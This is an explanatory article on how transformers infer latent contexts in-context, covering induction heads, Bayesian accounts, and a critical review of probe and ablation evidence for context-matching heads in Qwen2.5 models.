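# How transformers infer latent contexts, and how ablation tests check the explanation

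## What is a latent context, and why does it make prediction from a prompt harder?

In-context learning is the improvement in a language model's predictions that comes from information in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights. For example, a model predicts the last page of a story better when the prompt also contains the earlier pages. The earlier text supplies, among other things, a latent context, which is an unstated variable that determines which word tends to follow which. In a travel diary from Texas, "Antonio" usually follows "San", while in one from California "Francisco" is more likely. The diary may never name the state, but transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, often predict well in such cases. Since 2021, researchers have tried to find the parts of the network responsible, largely by switching parts off and measuring how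 much the predictions worsen. It is harder than it looks to determine how much this method can prove.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each point in a text, it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights to give high probability to the tokens that actually come next. The usual measure of error is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. In-context learning shows up as a loss that falls along the text. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found that the loss was about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) lower at the 500th token than at the 50th, across models of many sizes. This means that the models gave the correct token roughly one and a half times the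 probability at the later position, on a geometric average.

A transition matrix is the simplest description of which token tends to follow which. Each token has a row that lists the probability of every possible next token. A Markov chain draws each new token from the row of the token before it. Many studies train small transformers on Markov chains because the experimenter knows the true probabilities and can work out how good a prediction could be. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, gave every training sequence its own random matrix, so the model could learn the matrix only from the prompt. The right approach there is to count bigrams, or pairs of adjacent tokens. With k tokens in the vocabulary, a good estimate of the probability that j follows i is (cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k), where cᵢⱼ is the number of times j has followed i so far and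 Nᵢ is the number of transitions out of i.

### The induction circuit

Inside a transformer each token position has its own vector, and every component adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at one position using only what is already there. Attention heads move information between positions. For position i, a head computes

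zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ, the value, is a linear transformation of the residual vector at position j, and aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. The shares are positive and add up to one. The head computes them by comparing a query vector from position i with a key vector from each position j up to and including i. It then applies another linear map to zᵢ and adds the result to the residual vector at position i. After the last layer, the model converts the residual vector into a score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

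A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a particular computation. Elhage and colleagues found the best-known example, the induction circuit, in two-layer transformers without MLP layers. For example, a prompt might contain "Mrs Dursley" and, some lines later, "Mrs" again, with each word treated as a single token. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes information about that token into the residual stream, so the position of "Dursley" now carries the information that "Mrs" came just before. In the second layer, an induction head forms a query from the current token, "Mrs", and compares it with keys built from that information. The key at "Dursley" matches, so the head attends to that position and copies the token, which raises the logit of "Dursley" as the next token. The rule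 works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never occurred together in training.

Olsson and colleagues turned this finding into a general account of in-context learning. They followed 34 transformers through training and saw induction heads form in the same short window in which in-context learning jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. They also used ablation, which replaces a component's contribution during a forward pass with zero or some reference value and measures how the model's behaviour changes. In small transformers without MLP layers, ablating the induction heads removed nearly all in-context learning. They did not ablate their largest models, and they acknowledged that another mechanism might form in the same window and account for some of the in-context learning.

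Their material also includes a case where the rule makes prediction worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice, and then "Mrs Potter" appears. The models were worse at predicting "Potter" there after the induction heads had formed than before.

When a token has occurred many times, an induction head can spread its attention over all the successors, so the formula for zᵢ gives an average. If every successor gets equal attention, the average is the bigram frequency. Edelman and colleagues call a head that does this a statistical induction head. They proved that two attention layers with one head each can compute the bigram frequencies, and their trained models came close to the best possible predictions. Averaging over all the successors was correct in their setting because the same matrix applied throughout the sequence.

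A latent context that changes partway through the prompt removes that justification. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) uses sequences built from chunks such as a b c, b c a and c b a, in random order. In the second chunk a follows c, and in the third b follows c. A head that attends equally to everything that followed c will divide its attention between a and b however long the prompt grows. The paper's English example is a prompt that mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then mentions the Alamo again and ends at "San".

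An obvious remedy is to match more than one token, and the induction circuit can be extended to do this. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) constructs a version in which several first-layer heads copy the last k tokens and the second layer compares whole histories. The weight on each earlier position grows exponentially with the number of matching tokens. If every match has the same strength β, n matches give a weight of e^(βn). With β = 2 and a two-token history, a full match gets a weight of about 55, a half match about 7 and no match 1. As β grows, only full matches matter and the circuit reduces to strict counting, so the counting head is a limiting case of this more flexible circuit. Transformers trained for the paper showed the predicted attention patterns.

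Longer matches solve the problem when the last few tokens reveal the context. They help less when the cue lies further back, and exact long matches are rare anyway, since a vocabulary of only ten tokens allows a thousand different three-token histories. Heads in real models may not be limited to exact matches. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in a 40-layer model that had to match lines such as "January bird" with earlier lines of the same category, a month followed by an animal. It put about 65% of its attention on correct positions and often skipped lines that only shared a word.

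### What an ideal predictor would do

Suppose contexts A and B are equally likely at the start, and token y follows token x with probability 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B. The predictor has access to both probabilities but not to the context, so its first prediction for y after x is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Now x occurs and y follows. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each context by the probability of y following x in that context, which yields 0.45 for A and 0.05 for B. Dividing 0.45 by the sum of the two gives a posterior probability of 0.9 for A. The next time x appears, the predicted probability of y is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A second x-to-y transition multiplies the odds by nine again, to 81 to 1. This raises the posterior for A to about 0.988 and the predicted probability of y to about 0.890, close to its maximum of 0.9. If some other token had followed x, the odds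 would have shifted towards B by the same factor.

The counting formula is slower. With two possible successors, it gives 2/3 after one transition and 3/4 after two, because it estimates a probability from scratch, whereas the ideal predictor only chooses between two known ones. Still, counting would eventually reach 0.9 if the context never changed.

The pooled frequency never converges to the ideal prediction if the prompt alternates between stretches of A and stretches of B. Suppose x has occurred 100 times, half of them in each context, and y followed 50 times. A new stretch begins, equally likely to be of either type, and y follows the first x in it. The pooled estimate of the probability that y follows the next x rises from 50/100 to 51/101, or about 0.505. The ideal predictor's estimate rises to 0.82 if it can tell where the stretch began. Real text seldom marks the boundary, so the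 predictor must also infer the switch. Over a long prompt, the pooled estimate's average loss is about 0.69 nats at each x, compared with 0.33 for a predictor that knows the context, and more text does not narrow the gap.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, were the first to interpret in-context learning in this way, according to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023). In their model every training document has a latent "concept", which fixes the transition matrix of a hidden Markov model: a Markov chain over unseen states, each of which emits visible tokens. To continue a prompt, the predictor averages over concepts:

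p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The 0.82 above is this sum with two terms. Xie and colleagues write an integral instead, to allow for a continuum of concepts. A prompt made of separate worked examples differs from ordinary documents because the jumps between examples are improbable under any concept. They proved that inference still succeeds if each example provides more evidence about the concept than the jumps obscure. The weight of every wrong concept then shrinks exponentially with the number of examples.

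They tested the idea on artificial text from five concepts, about ten million tokens in all. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept, when its transitions were random, and when the prompt came from a concept outside the five. These failures are good evidence that latent structure in the training data matters. They reveal little about the mechanism, because LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network with no attention heads, did better than the transformers, with 95.8% accuracy against 84.7% for the largest transformer in one comparison. The Bayesian account describes what a good predictor should compute, but not which components compute it.

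Researchers dispute whether large language models behave like Bayesian predictors. A Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after the next observation, a rule known as the martingale property. The example obeys this rule, since the initial 0.5 is the average of 0.82 (if y follows) and 0.18 (if it does not). *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence from the same year that language models violate the rule on data whose order should not matter.

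### Three things called latent context

In some papers, such as Xie and colleagues', the latent context is one of a finite set of processes used to generate the training data. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) also uses a finite set, made up of K Markov chains over ten tokens whose transition matrices are drawn before training and then kept fixed. A network can store these matrices in its weights and use the prompt only to identify the right one. This takes less text than counting transitions, for the reason the worked example illustrates, but it fails on a chain outside the set. Gibson and colleagues found that transformers trained on few chains learned to identify them, while those trained on many learned to count transitions, which also works on new chains.

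Saanum and colleagues use "latent context" for a type of chunk that exists only within the prompt. They draw eight random tokens from a pretrained model's vocabulary, put them in four different orders, and repeat each order eight times, shuffling the resulting chunks into a sequence of 256 tokens. The model's weights can't store these orders in advance, so a circuit that selects among stored matrices would not help. The model has to infer from the prompt both what the chunk types are and which type the current chunk belongs to. The worked example covers only the second task, because its predictor is given the 0.9 and the 0.1 at the start.

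In D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, what the model has to infer is a set of weights on past positions. There is a single transition matrix π, the same for all sequences, and the model can learn it in training. But the token that determines the next one may lie one step back, or two, or up to m, and the process picks the distance at random each time. The probability that the next token is j is

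λ₁ π(y₁, j) + λ₂ π(y₂, j) + … + λₘ π(yₘ, j)

where y₁ is the latest token, y₂ the one before it, and so on. The weights λ add up to one, and each sequence gets a new set. If the latest token makes j likely (0.9), the one before makes it unlikely (0.1), and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the probability of j is 0.7. The latent variable here is continuous and stays constant throughout the sequence, so there is no switch to detect and no list to choose from.

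Besides ablation, researchers often use linear probes and activation patching to look for such variables inside a network. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a variable from a model's internal activations. Saanum and colleagues used probes to identify what they call context-matching heads, whose output shows whether the current chunk is of the same type as the previous one. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from a run on another input. In the two-context example, one could insert a head's output from a prompt in context A into a run on a prompt in context B. If that output carries the context to the rest of the network, the probability of y after x should rise from near 0.1 towards 0.9.

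## Which attention heads track latent contexts in pretrained language models?

Saanum and colleagues searched for heads that respond to latent contexts in models that other groups had pretrained on ordinary text. They report that some induction heads come to attend only to successors from the matching context as a prompt grows. They also report that a linear probe on the outputs of certain other heads can detect whether two neighbouring chunks are of the same type. They propose that both kinds of head belong to one circuit, in which the second kind gathers information about the context and the induction heads use it to choose among successors. In the abstract of their September 2025 preprint, they describe this as "a complete mechanistic account" of how language models predict such patterns.

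### A task with nested contexts

The test sequences come in three orders. A first-order sequence repeats a single chunk, such as a b c. Every token has only one successor, so an ordinary induction head can predict everything after the first repetition.

A second-order sequence is the random mixture of chunks from the earlier example, here labelled α = a b c, β = b c a and γ = c b a. No model can predict which chunk will come next, but a model that identifies the current chunk can predict the rest of it.

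In a third-order sequence, the chunks themselves form larger chunks, such as φ = α γ β, ψ = β α γ and Ω = γ α β, and only the order of the larger chunks is random. The step from one small chunk to the next is now predictable too, but predicting it may require looking further back. In ψ, β α (b c a a b c) is followed by γ, which begins with c. In Ω, γ α (c b a a b c) is followed by β, which begins with b. The last four tokens before the step are the same in both cases, so predicting the next token requires looking at least as far back as the fifth token from the end.

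Saanum and colleagues used 256-token second-order sequences with V = 8 distinct tokens and P = 4 permutations, each occurring N = 8 times. For third-order sequences, they reduced V to 4, combined the four permutations into P′ = 4 larger chunks, and repeated each chunk eight times. This gives 8 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 512 tokens, whereas V = 8 would have given 1,024. They averaged accuracy over 32 different sequences.

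The main experiments used three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), these have 24, 28 and 36 layers, with 14, 12 and 16 attention heads per layer, or 336, 336 and 576 heads in all. Saanum and colleagues repeated part of the work on Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B and obtained much the same results. This is good evidence that the pattern is not specific to one training run, though all seven models are small. The sequences look nothing like natural text, but the models learned to predict them accurately from the prompt alone.

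### Adaptive and static induction heads

Saanum and colleagues identified the induction heads with a standard test, in which a sequence of random tokens appears twice. If the prompt is p q r s p q r s, an ideal induction head attends from the second q to the first r, and from the second r to the first s. They compared each head's attention matrix with this ideal pattern and kept the heads that matched well.

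An induction head, as Olsson and colleagues define it, attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). The test measures only prefix matching, which often serves as a proxy for both. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) compared prefix-matching scores on random sequences with scores on well-formed input and found a similar distribution across heads. The choice of test text may therefore matter little, but a high score on either kind of text doesn't show that a head copies.

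Scores on random repetition also don't distinguish a head that chooses among successors from one that attends to all of them, because each token has exactly one earlier successor. Saanum and colleagues therefore scored the induction heads again on the hierarchical sequences.

For second-order sequences, they counted how often a token attended to a successor from an earlier chunk of the same type. In the lettered example, a c inside β should attend to the a that followed c in earlier β chunks, not to the b that followed c in γ. A head that attended evenly to all the successors would put only about a quarter of its attention on the right type by the end of a real sequence, because each of the four types makes up a quarter of the chunks.

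The third-order score considered only tokens at predictable steps between small chunks. To count, such a token had to attend to a successor from an earlier instance of the same larger chunk, which is stricter than correct prediction requires. In the example, α leads to γ in both φ and ψ, so a head processing a token in ψ could find the right next token by attending to an earlier φ, but this would not count toward its score.

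Every model had several induction heads that improved on these measures as the prompt grew, called adaptive induction heads. Other induction heads, called static, kept dividing their attention among the successors. The adaptive heads were in later layers than the static ones. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, head 19-3 (layer 19, head 3, both counted from zero) is adaptive and head 2-3 is static.

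We would expect this arrangement if adaptive heads depend on contextual information that earlier layers compute first. An adaptive head's weights stay fixed during the prompt, but the vectors it receives change, and so do its queries and keys. Depth alone doesn't prove this dependence. The published learning curves also average the five best heads in each model, so they show how the most successful heads behave rather than what is typical. Saanum and colleagues also found heads that failed the induction test but still learned to attend to the right context, so adaptive attention is not limited to induction heads.

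### The same heads on English sentences

Saanum and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B the prompt about San Antonio and San Francisco to see whether adaptive heads behave similarly on natural text. Head 19-3 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while head 2-3 attended about equally to both.

Because a single sentence is weak evidence, they wrote 16 prompts of this kind and presented each with its two options in both orders, which made 32 test cases. One prompt introduces David Chen and David Lee, and the speaker then calls the one whose last name has only three letters. Another describes two invented planets, Fulty and Julty, of which Fulty gets less sunlight. The speaker likes the sun and so travels to one of them, and the prompt ends just before the planet's name. The adaptive heads again attended more to the correct option, and the static heads showed no such preference.

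These results support the distinction between adaptive and static heads, but the heads are very unlikely to work here as they do in the synthetic task. Attention only reaches backwards, and in the original order of the San Antonio prompt, the first mention of the Alamo comes after "Antonio" and before "Francisco". A head that simply attended to a successor with the Alamo somewhere before it would therefore choose "Francisco", the wrong answer. The model may instead prefer "Antonio" because it learned in training that the Alamo is in San Antonio, or because an earlier head linked the second "Alamo" to the first and picked up the nearby city name. The model can't have learned the answer for Fulty and Julty in training, so there it has to use the comparison in the prompt.

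### Context-matching heads

Saanum and colleagues asked how adaptive heads learn in context if in-context learning itself depends on such heads. They reasoned that if the model represented the type of chunk each token belongs to, an induction head could use that representation in its queries and keys. They looked for such a representation with a linear probe on every attention head.

The probe predicts whether a chunk is of the same type as the one just before it, using the head's output zᵢ averaged over all the tokens in the chunk. It is an L2-regularised logistic regression (a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights), trained on 75% of the data from 64 sequences generated for this part and tested on the other 25%.

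They reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on "same" chunks and the accuracy on "different" chunks. Plain accuracy would mislead because, after any chunk in a second-order sequence, only 7 of the other 31 chunks are of the same type. A probe that always answered "different" would be right about 77% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

Several heads scored above 90% for second-order chunks. Saanum and colleagues call high-scoring heads context-matching heads and set the threshold at 85% in their later experiments. Scores for third-order chunks were lower but still well above chance. They peaked in later layers than the second-order scores, and the peaks rose with model size. Saanum and colleagues take this to mean that a model must represent the small chunks before it can represent the larger ones, which fits the order of the layers.

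The published plot shows only the best head in each layer, so readers can learn little from it about how many heads carry the information. Picking the best of twelve heads also inflates the score somewhat, though not enough to matter for the main result. With about 500 test chunks, a quarter of the second-order data, the best of twelve uninformative heads would typically reach around 54% by luck, far below 90%.

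A more serious problem is that the label records only whether a chunk has the same context as the one before it. In the sequence α α β β, the second and fourth chunks are both labelled "same", although one is α and the other β. In α β α, the third chunk is labelled "different", although an adaptive induction head there should attend to the first. A head could therefore score 100% on the probe without indicating which context applies, and an adaptive induction head needs this information to find matching chunks further back. The choice of label was practical, because every sequence has new tokens and new permutations, so "same" and "different" carry over between sequences but "type α" does not. However, whenever a chunk repeats its predecessor, the last eight tokens are a copy of the eight before them, so a head that responded to immediate repetition would pass the probe without representing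 any context.

Averaging over the chunk also hides when the information becomes available. To help with prediction, it must be available near the start of the chunk, while there are still tokens to predict, but a high score on the average could come mostly from later tokens.

### From token to prediction

Saanum and colleagues then examined the attention patterns of two heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A probe could decode the second-order label from either head with more than 90% accuracy. Head 13-4 always attends from each token to the one before it, so it looks like an ordinary previous-token head. Head 14-8 attends to several preceding tokens at once.

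Head 13-4's high score suggests that the vectors it moves already contain more than token identity when they reach it, after thirteen earlier layers. If the head passed on only the identity of the previous token, its average output over a chunk would barely depend on token order, because every second-order chunk contains the same eight tokens. The only difference would come from the boundary, where the final token of the previous chunk replaces the final token of the current one. That difference vanishes when the two chunks are of the same type. Otherwise it points in a random direction that depends on the tokens drawn, so a linear probe trained across many sequences could extract almost no information from it. Head 13-4 may help infer the context, or it may forward the result of an inference made elsewhere.

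To illustrate the proposed circuit, suppose one type of chunk contains d g b, another contains f g h, and the model has just read d g in a new chunk of the first type.

1. The position of the current g starts out with information about g alone.
2. A previous-token head attends from g to d and adds information about d. The same head has already acted at every earlier position, so each earlier b and h carries the information that g came just before.
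3. Other heads bring in tokens from further back. A head like 14-8 can do this in one step. A chain of previous-token heads in successive layers can do it too, because each head copies a vector to which the one below has already added an older token. The earlier b now carries d g, and the earlier h carries f g.
4. The accumulated history lets the model represent which latent context each position belongs to.
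5. An adaptive induction head in a later layer compares a query from the current position with keys from the earlier ones. Both b and h match as successors of g, but only b also matches in context.
6. The head attends to b and copies it, which raises the logit of b as the next token.

The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Attention maps show directly that heads 13-4 and 14-8 attend to the positions that steps 2 and 3 require. The probe provides evidence about step 4, but only through the same-or-different label. For steps 5 and 6, the attention scores show that some heads select the right successors, but not what information in the queries and keys leads them to do so. The evidence for the links between steps comes from ablations, in which removing context-matching heads worsened both the model's predictions and the selectivity of its induction heads.

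Step 4 may also be unnecessary. If the earlier b already carries d g, an induction head can match those two tokens directly, so the model doesn't need to represent the type of chunk.

### Tracking a context or matching more tokens

A head that works by such direct matching is called an n-gram head. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, found one in a small transformer trained on strings from random finite automata. Such an automaton emits a symbol each time it moves between hidden states, so its current state is a latent context that determines which symbols can come next. Each automaton had 4 to 12 states besides its start state. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, and the test prompts came from automata that were not used in training.

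The transformer had eight layers with one head each. The heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token, so between them they supplied every position with its two preceding tokens. The head in layer 5 then attended to whatever had followed earlier occurrences of the latest two tokens. In general, if xᵢ is the token at position i, a head that matches n tokens attends from i equally to every earlier position j for which

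xⱼ₋₁ = xᵢ, xⱼ₋₂ = xᵢ₋₁, …, xⱼ₋ₙ = xᵢ₋ₙ₊₁

With n = 1, this is an induction head that treats all successors alike. The circuit in layers 2, 3 and 5 is very close to the chain Saanum and colleagues propose, but it has no counterpart to step 4. Akyürek and colleagues noted that the layer-5 head did not favour tokens that came from the same automaton state, which it might have done if the model had inferred the process that generated the strings.

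The transformer's predictions were consistent with this explanation. Akyürek and colleagues measured total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. A distance of 0 means identical predictions and 1 means no overlap. A 12-layer transformer was 0.16 from a small network that saw only overall token frequencies and the frequencies of next tokens after the last one or two tokens. It was 0.31 from a classical algorithm that tries to infer the automaton, and 0.36 from the true probabilities. Two transformers that differed only in their random initialisation were 0.11 apart on average.

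A probe could detect whether two positions shared the same automaton state more accurately from the transformer's internal vectors than from those of other architectures. A model can thus contain probe-readable information about a latent state even while its attention follows recent tokens. The high decodability in Qwen2.5 is compatible with this, but it does not show whether the model uses the information.

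N-gram heads also improve the prediction of ordinary text. When Akyürek and colleagues built fixed heads matching one, two and three tokens into a 340-million-parameter transformer and trained it on such text, its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) was 6.7% lower than without them. Pretraining could therefore have favoured similar heads, whether or not it also favoured a separate representation of contexts.

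In the second-order task, two adjacent tokens are often enough to identify the type of chunk. A random permutation of the same eight tokens contains a given adjacent pair, in the same order, with probability 1/8. The chance that none of the other three permutations contains it is therefore (7/8)³, or about 67%, ignoring pairs that arise by accident at chunk boundaries. Three tokens are usually enough in the remaining cases. A head that matches a few recent tokens would therefore look like an adaptive induction head on most of the sequence, and good second-order scores are consistent with either explanation.

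Token matching is harder in the third-order task. At the end of a four-token chunk, the tokens that distinguish one larger chunk from another begin five places from the end. A head could still succeed with a long enough match, which may not need to be exact throughout. D'Angelo and colleagues' circuit can weight each position in the history separately and skip mismatches, so one informative token further back could decide the match. Alternatively, the model could summarise each small chunk in a single variable and compare the summaries. This makes the third-order probe results more interesting, but the label again indicates only whether the larger chunk repeats the one before.

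Evidence from ordinary prose suggests that heads in pretrained models match histories of more than one token and also use something beyond these matches. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, surveyed all 1,024 attention heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. Across all heads, a token that followed a one-token match received 1.7 times as much attention as the average token at the same distance. This ratio rose to 3.8 after a two-token match and 4.6 after a match of three or more tokens. Of the 107 heads with a strong preference for one-token matches, 101 attended at least 1.5 times as strongly when the match was longer.

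Oskin also compared 16 heads that read from earlier occurrences of the current word with a rule that selects the occurrence with the longest matching run of preceding tokens. In about a tenth of the cases where the heads pointed to a token to copy, they were right and the rule was wrong. In nearly four fifths of these, the occurrence the heads selected shared no preceding token with the current one. It typically came from the same scene or concerned the same character, sometimes hundreds of tokens back. This looks more like tracking a context than counting matches. However, the comparison is biased towards such cases because the heads and the rule tend to select different occurrences when there is little text to match, and Oskin did not measure how often a randomly chosen occurrence would share no preceding token. He also did not ablate any of the heads, so it is unknown how much Mistral-7B's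 predictions depend on the occurrences they select.

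## What did ablating the context-matching heads show?

Saanum and colleagues tested their proposed circuit with three ablation experiments. They removed all of a model's induction heads, then a single context-matching head, and finally all the context-matching heads. They removed each head by replacing its output zᵢ with a vector of zeros, so it added nothing to the residual stream. The single-head experiment is the best evidence for the circuit, but a simpler explanation predicts the same result.

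### Removing all the induction heads

Saanum and colleagues zeroed every induction head they had identified in each Qwen2.5 model. The 0.5B and 1.5B models then predicted second-order and third-order sequences at chance level. The 3B model stayed above chance but did far worse than before. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of other heads, chosen at random, which had little or no effect.

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) reports a similar result in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Ablating even a small share of the induction heads lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%.

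These results show that induction heads matter for repeating patterns, but Saanum and colleagues removed static and adaptive heads together, so we can't conclude that the models need heads that choose among successors. A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, suggests that if adaptive heads only choose the context, a model without them should still do clearly better than chance. In a second-order sequence with four chunk types, about a quarter of a token's earlier successors come from chunks of the right type. Chunks of another type have the same next token by coincidence about an eighth of the time. A static head therefore puts about 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/8, or 34%, of its attention on the correct token, whereas a random pick among the eight tokens is right 12.5% of the time. The smaller models fell to chance, so they had probably lost the ability to find successors at all.

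### Removing all the context-matching heads

To test the other half of the circuit, Saanum and colleagues zeroed all the context-matching heads, those on which the probe scored above 85%. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of heads on which the probe scored at most 55%, close to chance. They drew a new set of control heads for each of the 32 test sequences.

Removing the context-matching heads sharply reduced prediction accuracy in all three models. Removing the control heads reduced it much less, and hardly at all in the 0.5B model. Without the context-matching heads, the induction heads also attended less accurately to successors from the matching context, in both second-order and third-order sequences. The four models from outside the Qwen2.5 family showed the same pattern. The paper plots these drops but gives no percentages in the text.

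The drop in attention accuracy is better evidence for the circuit than the drop in prediction accuracy. The paper does not report whether any induction heads scored above 85% on the probe. If some did, the ablation directly removed their contribution to the prediction, and prediction accuracy would have fallen for the same reason as in the first experiment. Attention accuracy avoids this problem because zeroing a head's output does not change that head's own queries and keys. Its attention can change only if ablating heads in earlier layers changes the vectors it receives.

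This also reveals a weakness in the control, because the paper does not say that the control heads were matched by layer to the context-matching heads. A head cannot affect attention in its own layer or in earlier ones. If the control heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B were spread evenly across its 28 layers, about a third of them would be too late to affect the adaptive head 19-3. The context-matching heads may be in earlier layers on average. If so, removing them would disturb the induction heads more than removing the control heads would, regardless of what information the context-matching heads carry.

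Selecting control heads by their low probe scores may also affect the result, because heads from which the probe can decode nothing about neighbouring chunks may contribute little to this task in any way. The comparison depends on which heads serve as the control. In *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, zeroing random heads in the SpiritLM model slightly reduced in-context learning, while zeroing a set of heads that did not match prefixes slightly improved it.

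Even with a better control, the experiment could not have shown whether the induction heads had lost the context or stopped finding successors. Head 13-4, one of the context-matching heads, attends to the previous token, as the first head in an ordinary induction circuit does. If the ablation removed many such heads, the induction heads would have been worse at finding any successor, including those from the right context.

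### Removing head 13-4 alone

Saanum and colleagues separated these two kinds of damage by zeroing only head 13-4 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and observing head 14-3, an induction head in the next layer. They measured how much 14-3 attended to successors in general and how much to successors from the matching context. They averaged the results over 84 random second-order sequences, which were shorter than those in the other experiments. Chance level for choosing the right context was 33%, which fits sequences with three chunk types instead of four.

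After the ablation, head 14-3 still attended mostly to successors of the current token, but it lost almost all of its preference for successors from the correct context.

This is the most informative of the three experiments because the hypothesis predicts a selective loss. Zeroing a head can put later layers into a state that rarely or never occurs in normal use, which should impair many abilities at once. Head 14-3 lost one ability but kept its attention to successors, which serves as a control within the same head and on the same sequences.

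The control isn't perfect. Choosing among successors is a finer distinction than telling successors from unrelated tokens, so any small disturbance to the head might disrupt the first but not the second. Zeroing another head in layer 13 with an output of similar size would test this, but Saanum and colleagues report no such comparison. They also report the experiment for only one pair of heads, and the appendix on the four additional models repeats only the ablation of all the context-matching heads.

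Saanum and colleagues reasoned that if head 13-4 only copied the previous token, removing it should impair 14-3's attention to successors in general. Since that attention survived, they concluded that 13-4 helps integrate information about the wider context. The argument works only if 14-3 has no other source of information about previous tokens, but some of the heads in the thirteen layers before layer 13, which have twelve heads each, may supply it. According to the Alignment Forum post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, even in a small model, induction heads use information that arrives by several paths, not only from previous-token heads and the embeddings of the tokens themselves.

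### Matching a few tokens instead of tracking a context

If other heads do supply the previous token, the selective loss may occur because head 14-3 matches the last two or three tokens and 13-4 supplies one part of the match. Removing 13-4 would then turn 14-3 into an ordinary induction head, which finds successors but cannot select among them.

The circuit of D'Angelo and colleagues shows how this could happen. Suppose the current token has occurred once before in each of three chunk types, but the token before it was also the same only in the matching type. With a match strength of β = 2, the successor after the two-token match gets a weight of about 55 and each of the others about 7, so the right successor gets 79% of the attention among the three. If the circuit loses its information about the older token, all three successors get a weight of about 7, and the right one's share falls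 to 33%. Tokens that match nothing still have a weight of only 1, so the head still attends more to successors. This calculation extends the formula to an ablation that D'Angelo and colleagues did not study, but it reproduces both parts of Saanum and colleagues' result without any variable for the context.

The loss could also occur even if head 13-4 only copied the previous token. To match two tokens, an induction head needs information in its keys about what came before each earlier successor, and information in its query about what came before the current token. If 14-3 gets the key information from other heads and the query information from 13-4, removing 13-4 leaves it able to match only one token. The high probe score suggests that 13-4 carries more than the previous token's identity, but the ablation doesn't show that 14-3 uses the additional information.

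Oskin's figures for individual heads in Mistral-7B suggest that the second token of a match is especially important. In one head, the token after a one-token match received 21 times as much attention as the average token at the same distance, compared with 176 times after a two-token match and 147 times after a match of three or more tokens. The other heads he singled out for reading from earlier occurrences of a word also responded more strongly to two-token matches than to one-token matches, and most changed little with longer matches.

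Short matches would go a long way in the second-order task. Two adjacent tokens identify the type of chunk about 67% of the time, as calculated earlier, and the same reasoning extends to longer runs. Saanum and colleagues do not give this calculation, which treats the permutations as independent and ignores chunk boundaries. A run of n different tokens behaves like a single item when it has to appear in a fixed order without gaps. A random permutation of V tokens therefore contains a given run with probability

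(V − n + 1)! / V!

For V = 8, this probability is 1/56 for a triple and 1/336 for a run of four. The chance that none of the other three permutations contains the run is therefore (55/56)³, or about 95%, for a triple and about 99% for a run of four. Once three tokens of a chunk have appeared, a head that matches all three will almost always find only successors from the right type.

One earlier observation fits this explanation less well. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) scrambled a phrase from *Richard III* in three ways and repeated each version three times in random order. They found that head 7 in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B attended evenly across contexts during the first three chunks and only later attended to the matching one. In their example order, the third chunk repeats the first, so a head with a fixed two-token rule should already have favoured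 the first chunk there. Saanum and Schulz suggest that a learning process is at work, perhaps driven by prediction errors.

This is only one head, and earlier layers may need several repetitions before they supply a clean match. Still, the speed of learning could help distinguish the explanations. In the longer sequences, with four types and eight repetitions, only about 9% of chunks after the first eight are of a type that has not appeared before. A fixed matching rule should improve little after that point, so continued improvement would suggest the model is learning something more about the contexts.

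Saanum and colleagues often describe the mechanism in terms close to token matching. They write that head 14-8 may allow induction heads to match n-grams, and their conclusion describes induction heads as finding successors with "similar chains of preceding tokens". If "latent context" meant only such a chain, the latent-context account would hardly differ from token matching. But they also propose that the model represents which of the P chunk types a token belongs to, and none of the ablations tests for that representation.

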